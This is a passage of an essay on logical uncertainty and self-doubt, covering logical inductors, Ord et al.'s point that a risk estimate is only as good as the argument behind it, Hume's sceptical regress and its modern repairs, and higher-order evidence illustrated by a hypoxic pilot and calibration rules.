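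When a sequence of statements has no pattern that polynomial-time methods can find, the price of each statement approaches the fraction of them that are true. Assuming there is no quick way to predict very late digits of $\pi$, the price of "this digit is a 7" goes to about 10 cents. An agent can use the same method to decide how much to doubt its shortcuts. Suppose the paperclip agent adds up its boxes with a quick routine that rounds some of the numbers, and the routine gets one total in a thousand wrong in no detectable pattern. A logical inductor that keeps seeing the exact totals later will eventually price "the quick total for job $n$ is right" at about 99.9 cents.

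A logical inductor can also be nearly sure of each answer a program gives without becoming sure that the program is always right. If "this program adds correctly on every input" is true but unprovable, the probability it assigns to that claim stays below 1 by some fixed amount, even as the probability that the program is correct on each new input approaches 1. Gaifman suggested in 1964 that belief in a general claim should approach certainty as a reasoner sees all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues had to give up this condition because no computable method can meet it while also becoming certain of every theorem and keeping its beliefs consistent in the limit.

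*Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey for mathematicians, applies the idea to programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. A version with a limited budget treats a nearly found proof the same as no proof. The survey suggests that a logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it during the proof search.

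### One sum, on one evening

The paperclip agent can't use these guarantees to decide how confident to be in the total it has just worked out, because they only describe what happens in the long run. They would still hold if the market priced every sentence at 50 cents for its first million days, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a finite number of days.

The agent also cannot work out how long it must wait to become confident in a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every price below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. If there were one, a computer could use it to decide whether any sentence has a proof. The computer would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price level that the sentence failed to exceed on some day after the one the function gave.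 One of the two searches would always succeed, since the prices of unprovable sentences stay below a dollar by some margin. But Gödel's successors showed that no computer can decide provability in theories of this strength. This limit matters most for open-ended claims such as "this program never crashes", since for an ordinary sum the agent can wait for the calculation to finish.

A logical inductor also doesn't choose "what to think about", and Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to point it at one question. The total of the boxes is just one of the many claims it assigns probabilities to, along with Goldbach's conjecture. Those probabilities could help to estimate $q$ in the rule for one more check, but the agent would still need another method to decide whether the recount is worth the resources it uses, and to direct its computing to the boxes. In 1967, Leonard Savage asked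 for a theory of probability that takes account of the resources thinking uses, and logical induction doesn't provide one.

A third gap is that the proofs don't cover machine faults. They are about the prices that the algorithm defines, and a machine with a bad memory chip may print different ones. A finite number of wrong prices would do no lasting harm if all the later ones matched the algorithm's, but that doesn't protect a machine that goes wrong every thousandth day.

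Faults in the deductive process are worse, because theorems are never removed from its list. Suppose a faulty proof checker adds the false statement that the boxes hold 1,000,001 clips. That statement's price will approach a dollar. If the checker later proves the correct total and that both totals can't be right, no world is consistent with the list. The set of possible values of a trader's holdings then stops growing, so no trader can exploit the market. A single uncorrected error can therefore let any prices satisfy the criterion from then on.

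An agent could reduce this danger by recording "the checker reported a proof" instead of the theorem itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the framework works with any basic true-or-false events, including the bits of a webcam picture, so a logical inductor could learn how often the checker is wrong. But this has the same limit as letting AIXI keep its tally on a disk, since the agent can now doubt the checker and still has no doubts about the algorithm that does the doubting. (Logical inductors do come to trust their own future prices, but that theorem also assumes the algorithm runs as written.)

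*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a trained predictor whose answer $Q$ approximates the exact probability $P_n$ that follows from its data. With enough computation one could find $P_n$, so a claim such as "$P_n$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3" is either true or false. The predictor gives the claim an intermediate probability because its computing power is limited. Suppose that, with probability greater than $1-\beta$, $Q$ is within $\delta_n$ of $P_n$. If $\delta_n$ is 0.01 and $Q$ is 0.25, the exact value lies between 0.24 and 0.26 unless the bound has failed. More computing shrinks $\delta_n$. An agent with finite time could use this error bar, which it can't do with a guarantee that holds only in the limit, but it has to get $\delta_n$ and $\beta$ from an argument that may contain a mistake.

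### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied mistakes of this kind in estimates of catastrophic risk. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a chance of one in a billion, they argue, the figure is really the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound. The theory behind it might be false, the model might not fit the situation, or someone might have slipped in the arithmetic. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

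$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed. The expert's calculation supplies only $P(X\mid A)$.

The equation is a standard result of probability theory, but a logically omniscient reasoner would have no use for it when checking a mathematical proof. The full text of a proof contains all the information needed to tell whether it is valid, so such a reasoner would set $P(A)$ to exactly 0 or 1. A value in between is useful only to a reasoner that can be unsure of what it could compute.

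Suppose the paperclip agent has a proof that its counting program will get an order wrong with a chance of 1 in a billion. It thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the proof is flawed, and that if it is, the program will get the order wrong with a chance of 1 in 10. Then

$$P(X)=10^{-9}\times 0.9999+0.1\times 10^{-4}\approx 10^{-5}$$

The chance of failure is about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the proof. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the agent found a proof with a bound of 1 in a trillion that was just as likely to be flawed, the total would hardly change.

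The agent should therefore put its effort into checking the proof. Suppose a wrong order would cost it ten million dollars, and a reviewer would catch a flaw nine times out of ten, in time to avoid the failure, and never reject a sound proof. The review would prevent an average of nine failures per million orders, so it is worth up to 90 dollars. Improving the proof's bound from one in a billion to zero would be worth one cent. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 in 100,000 and the chance of failure to about 1 in a million, which is still a thousand times the proof's bound.

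The 1 in 10 chance of failure given a flaw is the hardest number to defend. A program with a flawed proof may still work, so a flaw isn't in itself evidence of failure. Good test results might justify a much lower figure, but even at 1 in 1,000 the total chance of failure is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times what the proof alone suggests. The proof's own figure makes up most of the total only if the chance of failure given a flaw is below about 1 in 100,000, and an agent with evidence that strong would hardly need the proof.

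Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Physicists had calculated extremely small probabilities that it would cause a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues regard such an estimate as suspect when it is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument for it. The calculation alone can't support a probability so far below the error rate of similar calculations, though this doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

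An agent can estimate that error rate from how often similar arguments have turned out to be wrong. But it has to decide which arguments count as similar and trust its record of how they turned out. The 1 in 10,000 is then the conclusion of another argument that may be flawed, and the agent can apply the same equation to that argument too.

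## Does doubt about one's own doubt wear a belief down to nothing?

An agent that keeps applying this equation to its own estimates might seem bound to end up believing nothing. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume argued that logic requires this.

Hume begins with proofs and sums. He says their rules are infallible, but people make mistakes in applying them. He therefore treats reason as a cause that usually produces truth but sometimes fails, and he wants people to estimate how often theirs has failed. Once they take those failures into account, even a theorem they have just proved is only probable to them.

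He points out that experts already behave this way. No mathematician fully trusts a new proof on the day he finds it. His confidence grows each time he runs through the proof, grows more when his friends approve of it, and peaks when the learned world accepts it. Merchants with long accounts don't rely on the certainty of numbers, or on the bookkeeper's skill alone. They lay out the accounts in a way that makes the result more secure than his skill could. (Hume doesn't describe the layout, but he was presumably thinking of double-entry bookkeeping, in which the clerk enters every transaction twice and the two sides must balance.)

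Hume's doubt extends even to the shortest sums. We can shorten a long addition a little at a time until only two numbers remain, and nobody can say at what length probability turns into knowledge. If each small addition were certain, the total would be certain too. The count of a million paperclips fits this argument well, since tiny risks of error at each clip added up to a real doubt about the total.

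In the second, much more ambitious half of the argument, Hume says that an agent estimates its own reliability with the same fallible reasoning, so it must also allow for a mistake in the estimate. That allowance is itself a fallible judgment and needs its own allowance, and so on without end. Each one weakens the original belief, even if it comes out in the agent's favour, and Hume thinks no finite quantity can survive endless reductions. He concludes that the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

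Hume didn't think anyone loses their beliefs this way. After the first or second step, he says, the thinking becomes "forc'd and unnatural" and stops having much effect on belief. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. An artificial agent might have no trouble with a fiftieth step, so it would need to know whether the argument is sound. It also can't dismiss the argument by saying that a proof against all reasoning defeats itself, because Hume's answer is that the belief and the doubt weaken together until neither is left.

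### Looking again at the proof

Hume's mathematician grows more confident in his proof each time he goes over it, but in the sceptic's regress each new examination weakens the belief. The usual explanation is that the mathematician is re-examining the proof, while the sceptic is examining his own ability to judge.

Ressler (2007), in *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, reads the regress differently, as doubt about repeated verifications. Each confirmation is another judgment that may be mistaken, so it needs confirming too, and a weakness anywhere in this chain of evidence weakens the first judgment. Ressler leaves open whether Hume's conclusion follows.

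On this reading, it is hard to see how repeated doubt could wear a belief down to nothing. Even a fallible recount is evidence for the total if it agrees with the first count. The philosopher Thomas Reid made this objection in 1785, arguing that a second judgment that favours the first should strengthen it, even if the second is only probable (Peter Millican, *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, 2018). Hume therefore needs the other reading, on which each new doubt concerns the agent's estimate of its own reliability.

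### The missing term

Commentators often reconstruct that version as a multiplication. Suppose the paperclip agent has added up its boxes and got one million. It is 99% sure of the total if its arithmetic is as reliable as it thinks. It is 99% sure that its arithmetic is that reliable if its estimate of its arithmetic is sound, and so on for each higher level of doubt. If the agent multiplies these figures, its credence in the total falls below one half at the 69th level and below 1% at the 459th, and tends to zero as the levels continue.

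Reid also objected that endless reductions can add up to a finite amount. If the agent's doubts were 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, its confidence would settle at about 0.989 of its starting value. But this works only if the agent is more reliable at each level of doubt than at the one before. Robert Fogelin, a Hume scholar, replied that Hume only has to assume some minimum chance of error at every level, which seems reasonable.

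The philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg found a more basic mistake. Multiplication counts only the cases in which the supporting judgment is true. The total may be right even if the agent's arithmetic is less reliable than it thinks, because a careless adder gets some sums right and two slips can cancel out. Ord and colleagues' equation includes these cases in its second term.

To restore them, let $p_0$ be the agent's credence in the total, $p_1$ its credence in the judgment that supports the total, $p_2$ its credence in the judgment that supports that one, and so on. Let $a$ be the probability that a claim is true if its support holds, and $b$ the probability that it is true if its support fails. To keep the algebra short, assume that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every level. Then

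$$p_0=a\,p_1+b\,(1-p_1)=b+(a-b)\,p_1$$

The same equation gives $p_1$ in terms of $p_2$, and $p_2$ in terms of $p_3$. Substituting $n$ times gives

$$p_0=b\left[1+(a-b)+(a-b)^2+\dots+(a-b)^{n-1}\right]+(a-b)^n\,p_n$$

If $a-b$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, the last term shrinks to nothing and the geometric series in the brackets approaches $1/(1-(a-b))$. The agent's credence in the total therefore tends to

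$$p_0\to\frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

The table shows what happens with $a=0.99$ if the agent takes the topmost judgment for granted each time and then adds another level of doubt.

| $b$ | 1 doubt | 2 doubts | 10 doubts | 100 doubts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.937 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.566 | 0.500 |
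| 0 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0 |

Hume's result of zero appears only in the bottom row, where a claim is certainly false if its support fails. To get that result, this condition would have to hold at every level. If $b$ is zero at the first three levels and 0.5 at the fourth, the credence in the total can't fall below $0.99^3\times 0.5$, or about 0.49, whatever doubts the agent adds above that.

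Remote doubts matter little because the $n$th judgment affects the agent's credence in the total only through the last term of the expanded equation, $(a-b)^n\,p_n$. If the agent switches from complete trust in its tenth judgment to complete distrust, then with $b=0.5$ its credence in the total falls by $0.49^{10}$, less than one part in a thousand. With $b=0.1$, it falls by $0.89^{10}$, or about 0.31, so the agent needs many more levels before it can ignore the topmost judgment. But for given $a$ and $b$, the limit is the same however confident the agent is in that judgment. An agent with $b=0.5$ that is only 50% sure of its topmost judgment becomes more confident in the total as it adds levels, and its credence also approaches 0.98.

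Each further doubt takes away less than the one before, and the belief settles at a positive value. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that Hume confused the shrinking influence of the doubts with a shrinking belief. Millican doubts this reading of Hume's argument, because a regress that does so little damage would hardly deserve the importance Hume gives it.

### Zero or indifference?

Hume was describing the loss of all belief, but the multiplication leads to certainty that the claim is false, because that is what zero means in ordinary probability theory. An agent that only doubted its arithmetic would become sure that its boxes do *not* hold a million clips.

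Millican argues that Hume measured probability on a different scale. If $p$ pieces of evidence favour a claim and $n$ count against it, the strength of the evidence is $(p-n)/(p+n)$. Evenly balanced evidence gives zero, which corresponds to an ordinary probability of one half. On this scale, the third row of the table is the sceptical one. In general, the limit is one half whenever $b=1-a$, so Hume could accept the repaired formula and still reach his sceptical conclusion in some cases.

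One such case is a yes-or-no message passed down a line of people, each of whom reverses it one time in a hundred. After 100 people, the probability that the message is right is only about 0.57, and with enough people it carries almost no information. Hume discusses chains of testimony earlier in the *Treatise*, and Millican suggests that Hume may have thought of self-examination in the same way.

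The comparison is poor, though. If an odd number of people reversed the message, the original answer was the opposite of the one that arrived, but an agent that has misjudged its reliability may still have the right total, and may even be more reliable than it thought. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, call this the problem of direction. The possibility of an error in an estimate doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low, so it gives the agent no reason to lower its confidence rather than raise it. They add that doubting an earlier doubt might be expected to restore some of the belief.

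They try three ways of making Hume's argument precise, and in each a belief can vanish, fade a little, rise and fall forever or grow stronger. The outcome depends on facts about the case that logic alone doesn't supply. The same is true in the table, where the outcome depends on $b$, which an agent can't find by reflecting on its own fallibility.

### What can a defender of Hume say?

Lolordo's *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* (2000) defends Hume by denying that he attaches probabilities to propositions. On this reading, Hume follows John Locke in treating reasoning as a chain of ideas, and probability belongs to the connections between them. This may well be what Hume meant, but it is not much use to an agent that chooses actions by expected utility, because such an agent needs a credence in the proposition that the boxes hold a million clips.

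A stronger defence concerns justification rather than truth. Millican describes readings by Francis Dauer and Don Garrett on which every judgment needs a further judgment that the previous one was in order. If a belief is justified only when its support is justified too, a total that is right by luck doesn't count, so the second term really is zero and multiplication is correct. If every level carries a 1% chance of a mistake, the agent should be nearly certain that a long enough chain contains at least one.

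This makes the arithmetic work, but it doesn't show that the belief is lost. The product is the probability that *every* judgment in the chain is sound, and the total can be right even if some of them aren't. An agent with $b=0.5$ can be nearly certain that it has made a mistake somewhere up the chain and still be 98% sure that it has a million clips. To decide whether to ship them, it needs the 98% figure.

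Ted Morris, another defender, argues that the agent should assess its own assessments too, because stopping at an assessment of its answer is arbitrary. He calls stopping there "sheer dogmatism" unless the agent can show that its assessments of its answers are infallible.

Millican denies that reason imposes any such obligation. He imagines that he must solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if he gets it wrong. If he is worried about his answer, he should check the mathematics, for instance by putting the answer back into the equation. Estimating his own reliability won't improve the answer, and is useful only if someone offers to insure him against a mistake. If he has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, he should pay up to $50 for the insurance. If he then doubts the 95%, he should recount his past results.

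Millican allows one unusual case in which a third level helps. Suppose he has estimated his reliability many times, and later feedback has shown that his estimates are always three percentage points too high. He should then lower 95% to 92%, which raises the value of the insurance to $80. He should still give the same answer to the equation, since no other answer is nearly as likely. Above this level he has no record to consult, and people tend to become less reliable as their reflections become more abstract. Hume began by telling people to judge their reasoning by its record, and Millican thinks that following this rule means they should not add further levels. He suspects that Hume came to see this, because Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he recommended frequent review of one's conclusions.

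This is a good answer to Morris, since running out of evidence isn't an arbitrary place to stop, but it doesn't show that stopping early is always harmless. With $a=0.99$ and $b=0.1$, an agent that stops after one doubt will pay no more than $10 to insure against a $1,000 mistake, while an agent that follows the series to its limit will pay up to about $91. If those figures hold at every level, the first agent is badly underinsured.

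But it is hard to see how an agent could know that they do. Millican objects that an agent can use Atkinson and Peijnenburg's formulas only if it already has the relevant probabilities at every level, which he finds implausible. This is a fair criticism of the exact limit, but a weaker result survives it. The first equation makes $p_0$ an average of $a$ and $b$, so if the agent knows those two numbers for the first level alone, its credence in the total must lie between them, whatever it would have concluded at higher levels. With $a=0.99$ and $b=0.5$, no series of doubts about its own judgment can bring the credence below one half.

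Self-doubt is therefore bounded in the sense that concerns belief, as long as a claim keeps some chance of being true when its support fails. However long the agent reflects on its fallibility, it still has a credence to act on. That credence may be a poor one, because it depends entirely on $a$ and $b$, which the agent has to estimate. Suppose it graded its past sums with a faulty checker and estimated $a$ as 0.99 and $b$ as 0.5, when in fact its totals are right only half the time. Each further level of doubt would then bring its credence closer to 0.98.

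## What does evidence of unreliable reasoning do to a belief?

Hume's regress starts only from the general thought that an agent is fallible. Agents also get specific evidence that their reasoning may be unreliable. For example, a nurse tells a medical resident that he has been awake for 36 hours, or a computer's log shows that its processor overheated halfway through a count. This is higher-order evidence, which is about whether one has reasoned well rather than about the matter one was reasoning about.

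Philosophers often discuss this question using the case of a pilot. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small unpressurised aeroplane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer to a degree of 0.99, but she must do some calculations to find out which. She concludes that she has enough, and the readings do support that answer. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at great risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the person still feels clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this sort of calculation at this altitude get it right only half the time.

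Her readings haven't changed, and the oxygen in her blood doesn't affect the fuel in her tank, so it is hard to see why her credence should change. But it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific relying on a calculation that is no better than a coin toss.

Learning that the fuel gauge was stuck would be a more ordinary setback, because a stuck gauge is a problem for everyone who relies on it. The altitude is a problem only for Aisha, so an engineer on the ground who received the same readings by radio could still trust them. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) points out in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* that the news about hypoxia also suggests Aisha's belief was never reasonable, whereas a belief based on a stuck gauge would still have been reasonable when she formed it.

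### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that people in this position should lower their credence even if they have reasoned perfectly. His sleepless resident should be less confident in his diagnosis until he has carefully rechecked his thinking. In a more extreme example, someone solving a logic puzzle reasons that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. The solver is extremely confident, but then learns that the coffee he just drank contained a drug that makes 80% of people get almost every such puzzle wrong without noticing anything unusual. Christensen thinks the solver should lose confidence even if he is one of the 20% who are immune. He asks doubters to imagine that the conclusion was the dose for a critically ill patient, in which case it would be wrong to write the prescription without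 asking someone else.

The solver might argue that he must be immune, since the drug makes people give wrong answers and his answer is plainly correct. Christensen imagines videos of drugged subjects who insist on the same argument about absurd answers. The argument begs the question because it relies on the reasoning whose reliability is in doubt. It isn't circular in the usual ways, since none of its premises assumes that the solver is immune and its rules of logic are valid whether he is or not.

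Christensen concludes that an agent must "bracket" its original reasons, at least to some extent, when it judges how reliable its reasoning was. Philosophers call this kind of requirement an independence principle. Aisha can use what she knows about altitude and pilots, but she can't use her own calculation to show that she got it right this time.

The facts about Ferdinand entail the answer, and evidence about the coffee doesn't change that. The solver who lowers his credence therefore gives the answer less credence than logic supports. Christensen thinks this is regrettable but still the best response available, even for a perfect reasoner, because a perfect reasoner can receive misleading evidence that it is impaired. For example, a computer that has added correctly should assign a lower probability to its total after a false but credible fault report.

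Setting reasons aside also fits awkwardly with the usual Bayesian picture of learning. Suppose a scientist expects an experimental result on Monday that would strongly support her hypothesis. On Sunday she can say that if she gets this result *and* someone drugs her on Monday morning, the hypothesis is very probably true, because the drug can't affect the experiment. If both things happen, though, she shouldn't be confident on Monday. Ordinarily her Monday credence would match what she said on Sunday. (Christensen doesn't claim this as a strict counterexample, since on Monday she has also learned what day it is.)

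An agent can sometimes use the mismatch by reasoning before the trouble starts. Aisha could work out on the ground which readings mean that she has enough fuel and take the list with her. She would then have to trust only the list and her ability to read it. Christensen considers a version of this in which the scientist remembers her earlier credences perfectly. He says this may answer the doubt, unless the drug also distorts memory.

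### Can a belief survive the bad news?

Lasonen-Aarnio gives the example of a mountaineer about to abseil down a long pitch in the Himalayas. The climber has checked the anchor, the rope and the length of the pitch several times, and then gets evidence of mild hypoxia. The repeated checks give little reassurance, because the thin air may have affected all of them. Yet Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a correctly reasoned belief can stay rational despite such evidence.

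In her argument, Suzy follows a correct rule that requires her to believe something in her circumstances. She then gets misleading evidence that she misapplied the rule. Her circumstances are the same, so the rule still requires the belief. If higher-order evidence like this can defeat beliefs, another correct rule requires her to give it up.

One could write an exception into the original rule, but Suzy might then get evidence that she had misapplied the amended rule. Adding a further rule to rank the other two leads to the same problem, since she might get evidence that she had misapplied that one as well, and so on without end. Philosophers have also suggested a single "Über-rule" that gives the right response to every situation and that no evidence can defeat. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anyone could grasp or follow it. And if one rule can be immune to such evidence, it is unclear why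 the ordinary rules of inference shouldn't be.

She concludes that evidence of irrationality doesn't always make a belief irrational. But she thinks people who ignore such evidence can be criticized for showing a disposition that is bad for acquiring knowledge. She says most epistemologists disagree with her, and Graf (2025) still cites her as a critic of defeat in *The No-Defeater Clause*. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of higher-order defeat escape her main argument. Christensen is willing to say that Aisha faces a real dilemma, in which lowering her credence is the best response but not a fully rational one.

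The regress of rules shows that any finite agent, including one that ignores its altimeter, has to follow some rule without first testing whether it has followed it correctly. It doesn't show that the untested rule should be the one for calculating fuel. "Don't rely on sums done at this height" is a much simpler rule, and a pilot short of oxygen is more likely to apply it correctly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson as "level-splitters". On their view, Aisha's belief about the fuel should follow the gauges, and her belief about her reasoning should follow the altimeter. So she should be confident that she has enough fuel while thinking that her evidence may well not support this. "Steadfast" philosophers, including Declan Smithies, instead say she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Smithies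 argues that ideal rationality requires knowing exactly what rationality demands. His view avoids the split, but such knowledge is close to logical omniscience, which an embedded agent doesn't have.

### Believing against one's own view of the evidence

Philosophers call the level-splitter's combination of attitudes epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. Sophie Horowitz argues that if akrasia were rational in this case, some absurd reasoning would be rational too. Suppose Aisha makes twenty such flights and is 0.99 confident of her calculation each time. She can score her own record by counting each answer as correct. If she treats the flights as independent, she should be about 82% confident that all twenty answers were right, since $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$. A pilot who was right only half the time would get all twenty right in about one in a million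 sets of twenty flights. Aisha could therefore conclude that thin air doesn't affect her, without ever having landed and checked her answers against the fuel in the tank.

This is a strong objection, and it applies directly to machines. If an agent checks its counts with the same program that produced them, it will seem to have an excellent record even if the program counts badly.

But akrasia isn't always a mistake, as the case of the unmarked clock shows. Chloe is looking at a clock face with no marks on it and a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but her eyesight is too coarse to be sure. Say that the right credences for someone with her eyesight are 0.6 for the hand's true position and 0.2 for each of its neighbours. With the hand at 20, she should have a credence of 0.6 in 20. But she thinks it might be at 19 or 21, and in either case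 the right credence in 20 would have been 0.2. Her estimate of the credence that her evidence supports is therefore

$$0.6\times 0.6+0.2\times 0.2+0.2\times 0.2=0.44$$

She has a credence of 0.6 that the hand is at 20, and she thinks this credence is probably right, possibly too high and certainly not too low. She still shouldn't lower it to 0.44, because that is only her estimate of what credence someone in her position ought to have, while 0.6 is her best estimate of whether the hand is at 20.

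Horowitz accepts that akrasia can be rational when one expects the evidence to point away from the truth. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, rejects the general demand that beliefs fit one's beliefs about what one ought to believe. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, finds that his preferred account makes akrasia more common than people suppose, and thinks this might not be a bad thing. These views give the confident pilot little support, because the altimeter gives Aisha a strong reason to think she may have miscalculated, whereas the clock gives Chloe no reason to think she has judged the position badly.

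### Which credence is more accurate?

Miriam Schoenfield defends the lower credence by distinguishing the best plan to *make* from the best plan to *follow*. Someone who always leaves half an hour later than planned and has to leave at 10:30 should plan to leave at 10:00, even though the best plan to follow would be to leave at 10:30. She applies the same distinction to plans for forming beliefs, which she judges by the expected accuracy of the resulting beliefs.

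To put numbers on this for Aisha, one can measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between her credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if she has enough fuel and 0 if she hasn't. One plan is to be 0.99 confident in whatever the readings support. If she followed it perfectly, her expected inaccuracy would be

$$0.99\times 0.01^2+0.01\times 0.99^2\approx 0.01$$

A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so the confident plan is much better to follow. But at this altitude a pilot who makes that plan will end up 0.99 confident in an answer that is wrong half the time. Her expected inaccuracy will be

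$$0.5\times 0.01^2+0.5\times 0.99^2\approx 0.49$$

This is nearly twice as bad as a credence of 0.5.

Horowitz and Schoenfield note that higher-order evidence will predictably lead a perfectly rational thinker away from the truth. If Aisha is reasoning well, looking at the altimeter makes her less accurate, but she can't tell by introspection whether she is reasoning well.

Horowitz has two objections to Schoenfield's defence. First, if we judge plans by their consequences, the best one might be "have a sandwich before reasoning", which doesn't look like a principle about evidence. Second, the best plan may differ from person to person. Both are fair objections to a general theory of rational belief, but they matter less to an agent that has to decide what to do. Aisha, for example, should put on an oxygen mask before calculating again, even if that advice doesn't look like a principle about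 evidence either.

Much of the dispute with Lasonen-Aarnio is then about what to call rational, since she agrees that ignoring the altimeter is a bad habit. But an agent that maximises expected utility has to use some credence in its calculation. Suppose running out of fuel over the sea is fifty times as bad as diverting to a nearer airport. If Aisha's credence that she has enough fuel is 0.99, carrying on is half as bad in expectation as diverting, so she should fly on. If her credence is 0.5, carrying on is 25 times as bad. Anyone who holds that 0.99 is the rational credence needs to explain why she shouldn't act on it.

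### The calibration rule

Some philosophers think higher-order evidence is about what one's evidence supports, and others think it is about reliability. Christensen, interviewed by Marshall in *Disagreement*, takes the second view. He imagines two weather forecasters who reach opposite conclusions from the same data. An oracle tells them that both forecasts are perfectly rational. If one forecaster has been right more often in past disagreements, the other should still lose confidence. Likewise, an agent deciding whether to check its work needs to know how likely the work is to be wrong.

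Roush, in *Second Guessing*, published in 2009, turns this into an exact rule. If the judgments that an agent holds at credence $x$ turn out right with frequency $y$, the agent should move to $y$. Suppose Aisha has been 0.99 confident of having enough fuel on a hundred earlier occasions when she was short of oxygen, and that she did have enough on 80 of them. She should move from 0.99 to 0.80. In Roush's notation, $q$ is the claim, $P_i$ and $P_f$ are the agent's credences before and after, and $PR$ is objective probability:

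$$P_f(q)=P_i\bigl(q\mid P_i(q)=n\ \text{and}\ PR(q\mid P_i(q)=n)=z\bigr)=z$$

Suppose an agent believes $q$ to degree $n$, and learns that $q$ has a probability of $z$ whenever it believes $q$ to that degree. It should then believe $q$ to degree $z$. A track record is one way to estimate $z$, but the agent should base its estimate on everything it knows about its faculties. Roush gives the example of an eyewitness who is 0.95 sure that John is the murderer and then reads the research on how overconfident eyewitnesses are.

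Roush derives the rule from the widely accepted Principal Principle, that one's credence in a claim should equal what one takes its objective probability to be. Many Bayesians find it obvious that an agent that knows its credence in $q$ is $n$ should stay at $n$ whatever else it learns about itself. The derivation requires Roush to give up this principle in general, and she keeps it only for agents with no other relevant information. The rule can also raise a credence if the agent learns that it has been underconfident.

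When Aisha's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.80, her self-doubt grows twentyfold, so a check that is certain to settle the question becomes worth up to twenty times as much. Repeating the calculation in the same thin air won't settle it. In Christensen's puzzle, the rule lowers the solver's confidence to about 0.20. Christensen reports that some people find this obvious, while others think the solver should stay fully confident.

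The agent has to be careful about which frequency it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an estimate of reliability must take base rates into account. Suppose that 90% of planes on this route have enough fuel, and that a pilot short of oxygen gets the answer right 80% of the time whether they do or not. An answer of "enough" is then right about 97% of the time:

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.8}{0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2}\approx 0.97$$

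By the same method, an answer of "not enough" is right only about 31% of the time. The overall figure of 80% is wrong for both answers. Roush's formula avoids this mistake because it uses how often there is enough fuel when the pilot is 0.99 sure that *there is enough*, which can differ greatly from how often her calculations are right.

A more philosophical objection is that rules of this kind leave out the evidence. Roger White says that under his own version, the Calibration Rule, the evidence behind a conclusion doesn't affect how confident one should be in it. Weatherson argues against a similar principle, which he calls "Judgments Screen Evidence". Thomas Kelly objects that setting evidence aside makes rationality too easy. A pilot who makes a mistake in the calculation and a pilot who does it perfectly can both move to 0.80 confidence and both count as rational. Christensen answers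 that the pilot who got every step right is still more rational. This seems correct, but neither pilot can use that difference while flying.

### When the same mind estimates its own reliability

Once Aisha has moved to 0.80, she might ask how reliable she is when her credence is 0.80. Roush's answer to this regress is that each new step needs new evidence. The relevant record is now the occasions when Aisha started at 0.99 and then moved to 0.80. If she made that move on all hundred occasions, the record is the same as before and she stays at 0.80. If she made it on only some of them, the record is shorter and the margin of error is larger. The margin is about eight percentage points either way with a hundred occasions, and would be about 25 with ten. Roush suspects that the evidence often runs out after the first step, in which case the agent should stop there.

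A harder problem is that hypoxia may affect how Aisha reads her own record. People short of oxygen feel clear-headed, so she is more likely to overestimate her reliability than to underestimate it. If she takes it to be 0.95 when it is 0.80, she will value a decisive check at a quarter of what it is worth.

Aisha can reduce this danger by getting the estimate from another source, such as tests of other pilots, and by writing down before take-off what to do at each altitude. She still has to do some thinking in the air. In the interview with Marshall, Christensen replies that when the doubt is only local, an agent can use the reasoning it still trusts to assess the rest. Thin air may ruin a complicated calculation but leave intact simple thoughts such as "I might be hypoxic, so I'd better keep to my original flight plan," which Aisha could then use to judge the calculation.

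He also holds that it is rational to trust one's reasoning until there is a special reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent will become a sceptic if it must have independent grounds for *trusting* its reasoning, because it soon has no independent reasoning left to provide them. It can keep most of its beliefs if it gives one up only when it has independent grounds for *distrusting* its reasoning.

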